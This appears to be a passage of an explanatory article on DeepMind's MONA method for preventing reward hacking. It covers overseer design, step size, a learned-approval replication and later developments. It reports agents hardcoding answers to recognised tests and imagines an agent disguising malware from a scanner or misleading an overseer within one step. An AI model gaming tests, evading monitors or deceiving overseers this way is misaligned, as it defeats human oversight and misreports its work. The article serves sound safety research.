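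| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Only hacks that depend on something missing from the simulator lose their reward |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The third carries a risk even though nobody observes an outcome. In the loan experiment, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary revealed the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would do well.

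In the online discussion of *MONA*, Shah recommended one small exception for agents that operate a computer. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent a lot of silly mistakes.

A commenter there worried that such an agent would learn actions that impressed its judges but achieved nothing. Shah replied that an overseer who could see the agent's earlier actions would be unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. For example, if the overseer carelessly approved of clicking on a restaurant's menu when the agent was supposed to book a table, they would next approve of going back. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

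### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, and people understood how good it was only after the game. According to the paper, a MONA agent would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because a human overseer could not have predicted its value.

MONA makes an agent unlikely to learn high-scoring moves that nobody understands. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the score is a flawed proxy for what people want, such a move might be brilliant, or it might be bad and score well only because of the flaw, and people can't reliably tell which.

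Like Christiano's agent, a MONA agent can take a good step that its overseer wouldn't have thought of. It can also explain an unfamiliar step before the overseer rates it, although this gives it another chance to mislead the overseer. A commenter asked whether it would be simpler to let the overseeing model choose the actions. The researchers replied that in both language-model experiments the agent's true score rose during training. If the agent and the overseer start out as the same model, this means the agent has become better at the task than the overseer would be.

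Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. Instead, they recommended that developers watch more closely for reward hacking and correct the reward when they find it. They thought those systems could do only limited damage, and Shah said there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time.

They expected this advice to stop applying as agents became better at avoiding detection. Suppose developers train an agent to make money and penalise it when a scanner detects it sending out malicious software. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to disguise the software, because this protects its later income. Under MONA, it has no reason to do so unless the overseer thinks the disguised version is more useful, even if the overseer has never considered that the agent might disguise it. The researchers compared training against a weak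 monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They suggested that developers who can't tolerate even a few disguised failures might need MONA earlier.

### Harm within a single step

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from misleading the overseer when it can do so in a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a long series of conditions that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This works however good the tests are, so the agent doesn't need to prepare for it in the first step. The researchers were already penalising long programs, which removed the incentive to use this trick.

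They advise designers to shrink each step to the largest size the overseer can judge accurately, and to keep it well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage in one step. If an office assistant's step is a whole afternoon's work, the assistant can send a colleague a misleading email, wait for the reply and act on it before anyone rates what it has done. If a step is one email, the overseer rates the misleading email by itself, and the assistant gets no credit for what the reply makes possible.

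Shorter steps need more ratings. An assistant that makes 2,000 clicks in a day needs 2,000 ratings if each click is a step, but only 20 if a step is 100 clicks. Shah suggested steps of about 100 clicks for a weak agent of this kind. The safe length might be very short for a far more capable agent, and the researchers don't know how short. Turner's point that three paragraphs of English can seriously mislead an evaluator suggests that even one email may be too long a step.

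Another commenter proposed using AI debaters to help with the ratings. The debaters would argue about which of two possible next steps was better until a person could decide, and a model trained on the person's decisions would then rate most of the steps. The person would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one, if the agent could have reached the same point through several clear steps.

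Approved steps can still add up to something harmful, as when an assistant repeatedly moves a meeting by 15 minutes. MONA gives the agent no reward for finding such a series, but the agent may follow one anyway if every step looks best to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks, because they think bad outcomes that look good are hard to reach by accident.

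They are less confident about an agent that has acquired its own goals. It might understand its situation and take a single step that commits it to pursuing those goals later, even though nothing in its training rewarded this. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers what the training rewards, not the goals the agent acquires.

### Approval learned from examples

In the grid experiments, approval came from a program that already knew the right way to do the job. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval learned from examples. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The table compares his best run with results that DeepMind had released:

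| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval never blocked the camera to score twice, but it also failed at its job in 88% of cases. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The learned-approval agent's average true score was −0.363. An agent that wanders until the 50-step limit loses 0.5, so this score is about what one would expect if most attempts ran out of time.

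None of Heath's runs with learned approval had more than 3,072 training steps, and he ran most settings only once. With as much training as DeepMind used, the agent might have learned to do the job or to hack. His classifiers also needed examples that somebody had already identified as hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't require the overseer to recognise a hack.

### Since early 2025

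In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described MONA as part of its work on AI systems whose long-term plans people can understand. Shah said most of the team behind the paper had moved to other projects and that he would like others to continue the work. He thought more realistic tests had become easier to run since the team started, when it struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work with language models. There still appear to be no published tests on larger models, so the evidence from language models comes from one small model on two-step tasks.

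One reason for waiting has become weaker. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that reward hacking became increasingly evident in early and mid 2025, within months of Shah's remark. That alone doesn't make MONA necessary, since the researchers recommended it for hacks that developers can't detect or correct, and people had noticed these.
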